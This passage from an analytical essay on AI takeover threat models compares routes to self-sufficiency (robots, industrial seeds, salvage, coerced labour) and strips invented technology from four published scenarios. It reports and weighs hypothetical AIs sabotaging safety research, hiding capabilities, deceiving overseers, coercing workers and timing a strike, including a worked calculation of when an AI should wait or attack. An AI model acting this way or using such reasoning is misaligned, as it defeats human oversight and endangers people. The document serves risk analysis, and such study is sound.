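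These speeds apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of American output today but would make up 17 percent in Binder's fast-growing economy, and he finds that the change would take several years. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder assumes that machines can do every job.

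Chips may be the hardest part to scale. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck, though he still thought industry could grow quite fast. Binder's tables group many products together, so they can't show whether a shortage of one specialised machine would hold up everything else.

### How many robots there are, and what they can do

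In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Six more doublings would bring it to a million a year by 2028. But they don't trust the trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work. Production of robotic arms, which do have established uses in factories, was about 570,000 a year, doubling only every eight years.

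Denain and Rivière also consider a scenario in which robots become so useful at the end of 2027 that demand is practically unlimited. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest components would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year. In this scenario, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

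Benjamin Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is much more optimistic. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, he suggests that converted car factories might make a billion humanoids a year within five years. In a comment on it, Kokotajlo compared this with combat aircraft production in the Second World War, which he thought had grown about tenfold in one or two years and then slowed to roughly a doubling each year. If factories were making robots at a rate of 10 million a year by the end of the third year, production would have to double about every three and a half months to reach Todd's figure two years later. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots, so their estimate may be too low for a world with very capable AI, though even a superintelligent manager would have to wait for the first factories.

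Dexterity is another limit. Todd wrote in *How quickly could robots scale up?* in January 2025 that robots barely had the dexterity of a toddler. Lee notes that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, while picking something up without crushing it is hard. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals after a cut. Cotra suspects that robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do. Some evidence supports her, since Denain and Rivière note that better software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers. Lee thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

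### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Even with good robots, the AI systems would have to know how to run everything. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

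Cotra suggests two ways AI systems could learn this work. Companies could make a lot of money by automating it, so they may train AI systems to do it long before any takeover. More capable systems might also learn an unfamiliar job as a person would, by reading what they can, doing it badly at first and experimenting. The first route depends on chip companies letting AI systems learn from their staff. The second depends on how much time the systems have before something essential breaks.

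Lee also doubts that companies would automate the last few tasks. A specialised robot might do 99 percent of a job cheaply while a person carries parts to it and fixes it. This can be the most profitable arrangement for decades, but it would leave the AI systems unable to survive without people. He thinks extracting a resource from a mine in Chile will require somebody at that mine, and there are similar jobs all over the world.

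Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI could do without human workers. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. She assumes that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI will become much more intelligent overall. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

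### An industrial seed

An AI could avoid waiting for a whole robot economy if it had an industrial seed, a small set of equipment that could make more of itself and eventually rebuild all of industry. In his interview with Patel, Shulman imagines something like a very flexible 3D printer. It could be much less efficient than today's specialised suppliers as long as it made more parts than it lost to decay. The robots in the table above have to meet the same condition, but a seed must also make its own machine tools, chips and power supplies.

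Shulman considers this an extreme demand because the seed would have to be very large with current technology, and a small one would require technology that the AI had yet to develop. A NASA study in 1980 sketched a self-copying factory on the Moon that would start from about 100 tonnes of equipment. Its designers still considered importing the hardest parts to make, including electronics, from Earth, but an AI that had lost its human workers would have nowhere to import chips from.

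A working seed would remove the AI's main reason to avoid mutual destruction, so people would have good reason to look for such equipment. They might have trouble telling an early version from an ordinary automated workshop.

Molecular nanotechnology would provide the smallest possible seed, but only if we assume that it needs no supply chain. Engineered organisms might also multiply without factories. A reader of Forethought's report suggested starting with something like fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days, and merging them into larger creatures that could build mines and factories. Fruit flies show that biological growth can be very fast, but they provide no evidence that anyone could make them merge into creatures that can build.

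### Salvaged chips and solar panels

An AI might need very little equipment if it could salvage what humanity left behind. In an online debate about how quickly AI could take over, one participant imagined that all humans had suddenly died, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. In this scenario, the AI runs on one chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from scrap. Students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal under remote control. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips reportedly last for decades if maintained.

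His opponent answered that this equipment depends on modern industry and would fail within weeks or months. He expected the power grid to collapse within days, and thought an AI that hadn't already automated the economy might need 300 to 3,000 years to rebuild. When the first participant pointed out that his AI used solar power and didn't need the grid, the opponent accepted that it could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty.

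That concession means the AI would not need a complete economy on the day the last human died. But the example relies on some generous assumptions. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, while a 400-watt rooftop panel might average 70 watts over days and nights, so one chip running continuously would need about ten panels and some batteries. The AI might also need many chips. Shulman gives the example of an 80-terabyte model, which would fill the memory of 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Powering those chips would take about 10,000 panels. He expects AI systems to fit many of their abilities into smaller models, but a smaller model might not match von Neumann's ability.

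Starting with two robots is also risky. If each breaks down once a month on average and the other takes a day to repair it, the chance that both will be broken at once is about 7 percent in any month and more than half over a year. The first participant expected the AI to have many such sites, which would help with random breakdowns but not if the robots needed a part that none of the sites could make.

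The AI would have to make new chips before the old ones failed. The first participant suggested electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns on chips with a beam of electrons. It is far too slow for today's manufacturers, but he thought the machines were much easier to build, and an AI in no hurry could fill warehouses with them. This would replace the most complicated machine in the supply chain, though the AI would still have to make pure silicon and many other materials.

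The example also requires every human to be dead. Even the deadliest plausible pandemic might leave thousands or millions of survivors, who could smash the panels or take them. Salvage would do little to help an AI defeat humanity, though it could help the AI keep running afterward.

### Keeping people at work

AI systems that won control by conventional means could leave people at their jobs, or enslave them, as the LessWrong post suggests. They would need mass automation or new technology only to replace those people.

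Forced labour can keep an industrial economy running, at least for a time. In August 1944, about 7.6 million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of them held against their will, made up roughly a quarter of Germany's workforce. But human guards watched them, and the arrangement lasted only a few years. Shulman describes a more extreme form of control, from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which everybody carries a device that an AI can use to kill them. That might prevent open revolt, but it would be less effective against a technician who quietly did a repair badly, especially if the AI knew less about the machine than the technician did.

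Most people might keep working without such a threat. Someone who maintains power lines for wages could go on doing so under an AI government, particularly if their family depended on the electricity. Tens of millions of workers would need food, housing and doctors, so the AI would have to preserve much of the ordinary economy. The workers could still strike, and a strike at a few power stations or chip factories could do a lot of damage.

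This leverage would shrink as automation spread. Cotra asks about an intermediate stage in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do unskilled work by following an AI's instructions. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but would still take tens of millions of people. Cotra wants researchers to track how many humans the AI supply chain needs. If the number fell to a few thousand, AI systems could keep the supply chain running with people they had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

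## Four published scenarios with the inventions taken out

Several writers have combined hacking, persuasion, new weapons and robots into a single story of how a takeover might happen. To check how much the inventions matter, we can remove each step that uses something nobody has built and ask whether the AI would still end up in control. If it would, we can ask how much longer the takeover would take, or how much less certain it would be. We have to make an exception for the AI itself, because all the stories assume systems well beyond today's.

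The oldest of the four scenarios is Bostrom's sketch in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI 2027 (April 2025), by Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three colleagues, has two endings, and AI systems take over in the "race" ending. Joshua Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote a short story about a takeover within two years. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) includes a story about an AI called Sable.

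| Scenario | AI at the decisive moment | Research speed-up | Calendar time | Means of gaining control | Means of self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Superintelligence | No figure | Secret preparation of unknown length, then a sudden strike | A new weapon that copies itself | Nanotechnology |
| AI 2027 | At or near superintelligence | 50 to 2,000 for AI algorithms, no figure for weapons | Control by early 2028, killing in mid-2030 | Advice, lobbying and an automated military | Robot factories that people help to build |
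| Clymer | Superintelligence | At least 5 for mirror life, if it is a decade away | Two years | Hacking, a war started with false intelligence, and pathogens | Hidden factories with human collaborators |
| Sable | Below superintelligence until late in the story | No figure for physical research | Long enough for several waves of disease | Escape, human helpers and an engineered disease | Molecular machines, at the end |

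### Bostrom's strike

Bostrom's scenario has four stages, which Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 8*. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. It takes over most of that work and becomes superintelligent. It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly.

The new weapon appears in the last stage. Bostrom suggests the AI might begin this stage with a strike, using something it had developed and spread in secret. If the weapon could copy itself, the AI would need only a microscopic amount to start with. In one of his examples, nanofactories scattered around the world all begin making nerve gas or mosquito-like robots at a set time.

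Bostrom himself considers a takeover without this invention. He writes that a superintelligence might instead hijack political processes, manipulate financial markets, bias the information people receive or hack into existing weapons. It would then need no new weapons technology. He thinks this might be unnecessarily slow, because molecular machines work much faster than human minds and bodies, but by his account the AI would lose little besides time.

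The scenario loses so little without its inventions because Bostrom has already assumed an AI with "superpowers", which he defines as abilities that substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that was better at hacking, strategy and persuasion than everybody else put together would win without a new weapon almost by definition. The scenario is therefore poor evidence about what a weaker AI could do.

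In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he can reach his conclusion "without knowing anything about the detailed means" the AI would adopt, provided that the AI has no intellectual peers and people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. The first condition matters more when the invented weapon is removed from the scenario, because a slow political takeover might give a rival AI years to help the humans, while a sudden strike gives it no time.

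### The research that produces the AI in AI 2027

Most of the research in AI 2027 is on AI itself. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses its own systems to develop better ones, and AI 2027 expresses the speedup as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means one week of work with AI improves the company's algorithms as much as ten weeks without it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. The summary page gives 2,000 for superintelligence.

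These figures already include the time that experiments take. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. But progress is only 50 times as fast, because the copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. The June multiplier of 10 speeds up AI progress as a whole only about fivefold, since roughly half of progress has come from adding chips, and the supply of chips grows at its normal rate.

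These multipliers determine when a system capable of takeover arrives and how far ahead of its rivals it is. None of them is the research speed-up needed to develop a weapon, which also depends on laboratories and factories. If the multipliers are too high, the AI arrives later but could still use the same means.

They may well be too high, or the starting point too early. The authors thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that the scenario shows roughly their most likely outcome, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they delayed by a year and a half their median date for the first key milestone, an AI that can do the work of the best human coder.

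Early in 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress was very roughly 65 percent as fast as in the story, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If the whole story ran at that speed from April 2025, the events of December 2027 would happen in about May 2029. But 2025 was the easiest part to forecast. They wrote that everything after 2026 was much less certain, because from then on AI itself drives the acceleration.

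### What the AI then does with its lead

In the story, OpenBrain catches Agent-4 sabotaging safety research. A committee of company leaders and officials still votes 6 to 4 to keep using it, because a Chinese project is two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 gains power by being useful. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders talk to it for hours a day, and it arranges political favours among them. It might blackmail an official, but only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could persuade anyone of anything, and says the story would make sense even if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist.

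Comparing Agent-5 to a typical lobbyist seems too modest, since typical lobbyists don't get governments to hand over their armies. Agent-5 succeeds because its advice is excellent, its monitors have failed and its users are afraid of China. None of this requires a new physical technology.

AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. The AI systems first kill people with a new weapon in mid-2030, about two and a half years after the takeover, when they release a dozen pathogens and send drones after the survivors. Without the pathogens, people would still be alive in 2031, living on a luxurious basic income under a government they could no longer direct.

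Removing the new military hardware, such as insect-sized drones and better missile interceptors, hinders the plan more. Agent-5 could already attempt a coup in late 2027, but it holds back because humans could probably still shut it down. It needs physical power to prevent that, and existing kinds of drones and robots would provide that power more slowly.

AI 2027 has AI-run factories making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière found 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030 in their scenario of almost unlimited demand. The comparison is loose, because AI 2027 counts robots of every kind and assumes superintelligent designers, but it suggests that relying on existing technology would add years, during which Agent-5 would have to keep everyone's trust.

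Two inventions in the story are software, and one of them is harder to do without than any of the weapons. Agent-4 has about two months to build a successor that reliably shares its aims, and OpenBrain's researchers have failed to build an AI that reliably shares theirs. If Agent-4 also failed, it would have to attempt the takeover itself, with weaker abilities and after people had already caught it once.

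The second is Consensus-1, a joint American and Chinese system that secretly carries out a bargain between the two countries' AI systems. The authors acknowledge that nobody today can design a system that is certain to keep such a bargain. But by the time Consensus-1 appears, the two AIs have already agreed to support each other against the humans, so without it they would mainly lose the assurance that neither would cheat.

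Agent-5 gains control before it builds the final weapon, which also makes the weapon easier to develop. Suppose the pathogens are ten years away at today's pace, with half of that time spent on thinking and half on laboratory work. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has done a century of thinking in six months, or 200 times human speed, so the five years of thinking would take nine days. To finish in two and a half years, it would need laboratories only about twice as fast as today's, and governments are openly building laboratories for it. titotal's objection that an AI would first need a country's obedience doesn't apply, because Agent-5 already has control.

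### Clymer's war and epidemic

In Clymer (2025), *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, an AI called U3 becomes superintelligent and secretly takes over its developer's computers. It sabotages the safety measures and spreads copies of itself to rival countries and to networks that nobody controls. It fabricates intelligence reports to start a conventional war between major powers, then releases fast-spreading pathogens, including mirror life, and society collapses. The hidden industrial bases U3 has prepared with human collaborators outgrow what remains of the world's governments. The few survivors end up in managed environments.

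Every step up to and including the war is conventional. Governments have started wars on false evidence before. In 1939, German agents faked a Polish attack on a German radio station at Gleiwitz to justify invading Poland. But the German government wanted that war and knew the attack was fake. U3 would have to fool governments that have strong reasons to avoid a war and their own spies to check the evidence. It would also have to stop the war from turning nuclear, since a nuclear war could destroy the data centres and power stations it runs on.

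Mirror life is the clearest invention. If it is a decade away, developing it within two years would require research to move at least five times as fast. U3 also spends part of those two years becoming superintelligent. If that left only one year, research would have to move at least ten times as fast.

Without the pathogens, U3 is left with a war, and wars don't reliably destroy governments. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's people, yet the United States and the Soviet Union ended it with far more military power than they had before. A war might also make U3's position worse by putting every intelligence service on alert.

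The pathogens matter so much because U3's bases start out small. If the bases began with one ten-thousandth of world output and doubled every year, they would need a little over 13 years to match the rest of the world. If a disease cut the rest of the world's output by 99 percent, they would need less than seven. Even that is too slow for a two-year story, so U3 must also either build industry much faster or defeat the survivors with a smaller economy.

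Clymer's scenario therefore loses the most of the four when its invention is removed, even though engineered disease is less exotic than Bostrom's nanofactories. Because U3 controls its developer's computers, it would still have one good option, which is to stay hidden and make itself useful, as Agent-5 does. A takeover might follow, but probably not within two years, and the war would no longer help.

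### Whether Sable needs nanotechnology

In Yudkowsky's 2022 example, self-copying machines do nearly everything. The Sable scenario begins instead with a company called Galvanic training an AI, Sable, which escapes, acquires computers and human helpers, and causes a pandemic whose damage makes people rely more on AI. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a 40-minute video version, mentions two details that the video changed. In the book, the pandemic comes in several waves, and Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words.

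Nanotechnology appears in the last of the story's three chapters, when Sable has become superintelligent. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list that chapter's speculative technologies, which include artificial ribosomes and other molecular machines, tiny drones carrying botulinum toxin, and machinery that uses the oceans as coolant until they boil.

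The later story relies less on nanotechnology, because Sable already has a lot of power before developing it. If the last chapter's inventions were impossible, Sable might fail to kill everyone or to fill the solar system with computers, but it could still have control. However, the story does not rely only on conventional means, because the engineered disease is also an invention.

This doesn't mean that Yudkowsky has lost confidence in nanotechnology. He and Soares write in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they were aiming for "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, among plausible scenarios". They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and skipped from the start of the first chapter to the last. They consider that entirely plausible, but thought readers would find it less so. They also wanted to show how many options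 an escaped AI would have. They describe the ending, by contrast, as their best guess about what is physically possible.

Their point about options suggests a way to estimate how much removing one would matter. Suppose Sable has three independent ways to make humanity dependent on it, each with a 50 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 87.5 percent. Removing the disease leaves two ways, and the chance falls to 75 percent. Losing one invention makes little difference if the AI has many alternatives and can survive a failed attempt. The alternatives help much less if the first failure exposes the AI.

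Delay could also hurt Sable more than it hurts Bostrom's AI. Yudkowsky and Soares include no other AI as smart as Sable, "in part because it's realistic", according to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The lack of a rival may be realistic for a few months. But if Sable had to spend several years gaining influence without a pandemic, other companies would have time to build equally capable systems, and Sable would have to stop them or make a deal with them.

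Yudkowsky and Soares don't present the story as a prediction. They write in *Resources for Part II* that any particular path quickly becomes unlikely as its details accumulate, but many paths can lead to the same outcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares runs, takes the same approach in *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*. It describes general features of a takeover, such as the AI acquiring more hardware and staying hidden until it is confident that a first strike would succeed.

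A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, one of which is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Removing the inventions narrows that question. Sable does not need nanotechnology to take control. It can do without the pandemic only if it can gain as much power through ordinary business and politics, and AI 2027 gives the best developed account of how an AI might do that.

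### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions whether the AI would win as easily as that scenario suggests. He argues that the scenario gives AI superpowers to only one side, and he asks what would happen if both sides had them. He considers disease, hacking and persuasion, and concludes that none of them is certain to work.

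He calls the pathogen step "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes". By 2029, the world of AI 2027 has cures for most diseases, so people there should also be able to detect new infections early and clean the air in their buildings. But they apparently die in 2030 with hardly any better protection than people have today.

One commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, replied that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan we could think of. This may be true, but it makes the details of the scenario irrelevant, because showing that we could defend against a particular weapon would not be evidence against the claim.

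The commenter also replied that in AI 2027 the defences would have to come from AI systems, and the best of those systems all belong to the same coalition. If a defence threatened the takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Buterin's picture therefore requires several independent AI powers.

The reply is sound for complicated defences, because nobody could easily tell whether an AI-designed vaccine would work against a disease that didn't exist yet. The reply is weaker for simple defences such as air filters, which an engineer can test with a particle counter without needing an AI to read the result. People could install a great many filters before 2030 if they were worried enough, though Agent-5 would be advising their governments not to worry.

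Filters would save lives, but they wouldn't restore the control that people in the story lost in 2027. Buterin's points about hacking and persuasion matter more to takeover because they concern that earlier period. Officials would have needed their own trustworthy AI systems, capable enough to notice that Agent-5's advice always seemed to give it more power.

Whether such systems could exist depends on the research multipliers. If OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50 times as fast as people alone could improve them, a rival two months behind is missing about eight years of progress at the human pace. At a multiplier of 2, it is missing only four months, and its AI might make a good watchdog. The faster AI research goes, the less likely the two sides are to have comparable systems.

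The scenario's other ending shows what a capable AI on the human side could do. OpenBrain slows down, switches to systems whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. China's AI is also superintelligent and still misaligned, but it has less computing power. It agrees to cooperate in exchange for resources in deep space.

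## Which route opens first, and how much the risk argument depends on it

A scenario's author decides what the AI can do when it acts, but real AI systems would gain the abilities for some routes earlier than for others. If a simple route opened years before nanotechnology did, an AI might take it, and whether nanotechnology is possible would hardly matter to the risk argument.

### Christiano's ordering argument

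Paul Christiano argues for roughly this order in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems that are nearly as capable will have either killed people in "more boring ways" or greatly advanced human research.

An AI that develops protein-based nanotechnology will not take a world like today's by surprise, because earlier AIs will already have changed that world. If they have killed everyone, nanotechnology comes too late to matter. If they have advanced human research instead, the AI will face people whose laboratories and defences have also had years of AI help.

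Earlier systems might hide what they could do, which would leave people unprepared. Christiano doubts this, because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and training selects against systems that hold back. People should therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can develop nanotechnology. Shulman told Patel that an AI might systematically underperform even while its developers rewarded it for doing well, but he thought this relatively unlikely. However, training can only reward what developers test, so an AI could do excellent work on every task it was given and still be able to use its skills in ways nobody had asked about.

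So far, AI abilities have arrived in roughly the order Christiano's argument depends on. By September 2026, OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating for hacking, while Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not yet replace the leading specialists in biological and chemical weapons. The comparison is loose, since each company applied its own thresholds to its own model.

In the same essay, Christiano still sees a good chance that a takeover would look like an abrupt coup, in which people permanently lost power with little opportunity to resist. He thinks people tend to replace this possibility with tamer stories. He also doubts that waiting for robots would add much time, and guesses that less than a year would separate a world where AI only does research from one where it controls killer robots everywhere. That is much faster than the published estimates for humanoid robots,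 though armed drones are easier to make.

### Opening first and finishing first

The route that opens first may not lead to takeover first. Suppose AI systems capable of a slow economic takeover appear in 2030 and need five years to complete it. If systems capable of building nanotechnology appear in 2033 and need only one year to take over, they finish in 2034, a year before the economic takeover would. A conventional route that opens first also finishes first only if its head start is longer than the extra time it takes.

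Yudkowsky expects AI to improve so abruptly that the head start might be very short. But the time nanotechnology takes also depends on how quickly laboratories can run experiments. If it needed six years of experiments however clever the AI was, the systems that appeared in 2033 would finish in 2039, four years after the conventional takeover. Christiano's order can therefore hold even if AI improves suddenly, as long as laboratory work stays slow. The evidence that laboratory work will stay slow is better than the evidence about how suddenly AI will improve.

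### Whether an AI would wait

The ordering argument also assumes that early systems would be willing to act. An AI that could take over by conventional means with some risk of failure might prefer to wait until that risk was almost zero.

In Shulman's patient scenario, the AI hides while people build the robots and chips it needs. If every capable AI is patient, the conventional routes could stay open for years without anyone seeing an attempt. Gradual progress could then end in the sudden strike that Yudkowsky describes.

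An AI that waits risks being discovered or replaced, and Shulman told Patel that AI systems may also compete with each other over when the takeover happens. Developers will get better at catching it while it waits. They can set up fake opportunities to misbehave and use AI to help build lie detectors for other AI. Training could reward an AI for revealing evidence of a conspiracy, and Shulman says no successful human conspiracy has ever had to withstand such an incentive.

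Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of winning if it strikes now and a 90 percent chance if it is still in place in two years. If it has a probability r of being caught or replaced each month, its chance of winning by waiting is

0.9 × (1 − r)²⁴.

This comes to 26 percent at 5 percent a month, so it should wait, but to 7 percent at 10 percent a month, so it should strike now. The two choices are equally good at just under 9 percent a month. Companies that often replace their models and test them well therefore make early attempts more likely, but early attempts are also the most likely to fail.

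Every AI system capable of an attempt would also have to be patient. If ten systems could each make an attempt, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of losing patience within two years, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one would try in that time. A clumsy attempt would put people on guard against all of them, so the patient systems would have a reason to stop it. AI systems that cooperated fully could avoid the problem by agreeing on a date, but they would have to do so without their developers noticing.

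### What an example can prove

Yudkowsky and Shulman also disagree about what examples of takeover are for. Yudkowsky uses his nanotechnology story as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and an analogy with chess supports this use. An amateur who plays a far stronger chess program can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them, because anyone who could predict the program's moves would play as well as it does.

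When Patel raised this on Yudkowsky's behalf, Shulman answered that even a weak player knows that strong players win by building a better position and later converting it into captures. Similarly, people can't name the software flaw an AI would exploit or the DNA sequence of its pathogen, but they know a lot about hacking, biological research and power politics. Shulman's own lower bound is that the AI does at least as well as effective human politicians, which is known to be possible because people have already done it.

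His rule of thumb is that if an outcome is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to sketch several rough ways it could happen. He compares this to sampling from a distribution.

The chess analogy also leaves out differences in starting resources. Chess players start with equal forces, and even a perfect player with only a king would lose to a competent amateur with a full set. An AI starts with no army or territory, although it may have a great deal of computing power. We can't judge from the analogy whether better play would make up for the difference. Shulman's method at least requires us to examine what the AI has and how it could get more.

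*Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), an essay by José Luis Ricón on his blog Nintil, discusses the same idea using AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. The idea is that we can be fairly sure a very intelligent system will reach its goal but very unsure how. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Its supporters illustrate it with someone in the tenth century who tries to list every way to cool a room and never thinks of air conditioning.

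Ricón replies that air conditioning relies on physics that nobody knew in the tenth century, whereas we now roughly know the laws of physics. He does expect surprises in hacking, because software follows exact rules. In 2021, researchers explained how attackers had taken over phones by building a small computer out of the instructions for decoding an old image format. He is much more sceptical of surprises in politics. One commentator had imagined an AI starting a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy, and Ricón doubts that anyone could model the world well enough to plan that.

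But knowing the laws of physics leaves more room for surprise than Ricón suggests. Physicists had the basic equations for understanding the transistor about twenty years before anyone built one. His argument is more convincing for the broad steps of a takeover. He thinks we can predict that an AI would acquire resources, protect itself, get people to follow its orders and perhaps build robots, even if we can't predict the details.

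Shulman's rule of thumb works better as a reason for doubt than as a reason for belief. Suppose people could sketch a convincing outline for 95 percent of likely outcomes and 60 percent of unlikely ones, since a good writer can make many unlikely things sound convincing. Someone who started at 50 percent should then move up only to about 61 percent after seeing an outline, but down to about 11 percent if nobody could produce one. Outlines of takeover by conventional means exist, so takeover passes this test, but that is only weak evidence that it is likely. The nanotechnology outline still doesn't explain how to get from the proteins to the stiff machine.

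Shulman told Patel that he emphasised conventional means because public discussion had neglected them and people had more doubts about invented technology. He didn't claim that an AI would prefer conventional means. He thought takeover would be much easier than by the methods he had described if an AI could design biological machines that copied themselves and obeyed a computer.

### Fodor's critique

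James Fodor argued in 2022 that takeover stories, including Karnofsky's and Yudkowsky's, skip over practical difficulties with research, weapons and the manipulation of people. His objections therefore apply to both invented technology and conventional means.

He estimated that scientists were publishing more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they had about seventy years earlier, with no obvious increase in the rate of progress. He also objected to comparisons with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go in about a day by playing against itself, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas an AI scientist can't learn how nature works by "researching against itself".

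Fodor pointed out that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and that semiconductor factories take years and billions of dollars to build. People hired online couldn't build a nanofactory in a few months, however clever their manager was. He thought an AI could speed up research somewhat, but only if it already had extensive control over human affairs, which is close to titotal's objection.

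Some fighters have been developed faster than the F-35. In 1940, an American company finished the first P-51 Mustang, apart from its engine, about 100 days after receiving the order. But the company's engineers already knew how to build fighters, so the Mustang is better evidence of how fast an AI could make conventional weapons than of how fast it could invent new technology.

One reader replied that a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments, just as speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, beat ordinary good players by a wide margin. This analogy seems to help Fodor, because speedrunners become fast by playing the same game thousands of times. The reader's better argument was that there may be many inventions that would give an AI a huge advantage, and it needs only one where intelligence can replace most of the experiments. The reader expected the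 step from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots to take between a day and five years. Several conventional routes could succeed first if it took five years, but they would hardly have time to start if it took a day.

Fodor's third objection matters more for the conventional routes. Napoleon and Hitler won followers partly through personal presence, which an AI communicating by text would lack. A human front man could turn against it, and governments could freeze its money. Fodor also asked where an AI would learn to manage large groups. The same reader answered that people have often ruled through someone else, and that future AI systems would have read the whole internet and talked with millions of people.

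In the persuasion experiments of 2026, AI systems changed opinions by text more than champion debaters did, which supports the reader's view of their skill. But most of the effect wore off within months, which supports Fodor's doubts about loyalty. An AI can get around this by paying its helpers, but then it needs money that nobody can freeze.

### Ricón's test without the science fiction

Ricón noticed that accounts of takeover often relied on nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement or superhuman manipulation, so on Nintil he considers what an AI could do without them. His AI can still think and react quickly, remember everything it reads and plan better than people. He compares it to a version of Google whose employees share thoughts directly, have as much memory as they like and think a hundred times as fast. He believes such an AI would be an existential risk if it had enough time.

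In one of his sketches, the AI uses a stolen identity to register a company and poses as a reclusive engineer who has inherited money. It hires an assistant to attend meetings in person. It also invents colleagues on the company's messaging system, so the real staff don't wonder how so few people get so much done. The company makes robots until its factory can run without people.

Ricón himself sees problems with this plan. Employees would talk about their exciting jobs, and somebody would eventually notice a fully automated factory. He also doubts that the AI could develop good robots without trial and error and without experts on site.

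The exercise shows that the risk argument can hold without the inventions, but Ricón's AI is still far above expert level because of its speed. He also assumes that every safeguard has failed and that someone has given the AI the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. He says he is not estimating how likely any of this is.

Ricón argued that an AI would need large data centres, so a few companies with good security could contain it. Shulman, one of his reviewers, replied that scattered computers would be more useful than Ricón thought, and that an AI could seize much of a data centre's capacity without the owners noticing. Another reviewer pointed to a simulation of training large models over the internet, in which training took at most 3.5 times as long even with the chips spread across eight cities on three continents. Ricón accepted this, but expected the owners of such chips to protect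 them better than most people protect a home computer.

He also criticises Karnofsky's estimate of the AI population for ignoring memory. By his calculation, the chips that trained the language model GPT-3 could do enough arithmetic to run about 125,000 copies, but could hold only about 90 in memory. Memory is a real limit, but it reduces Karnofsky's estimate by much less than these figures imply because, as Shulman explained to Patel, a model loaded onto a large set of chips can work on many tasks at once. Ninety loaded models might do the work of thousands of people.

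### Adding up the routes

An AI needs only one route to work, as people who worry about takeover often point out. But it is easy to overestimate how much extra routes add to the risk, because they all depend on AI systems wanting to take over.

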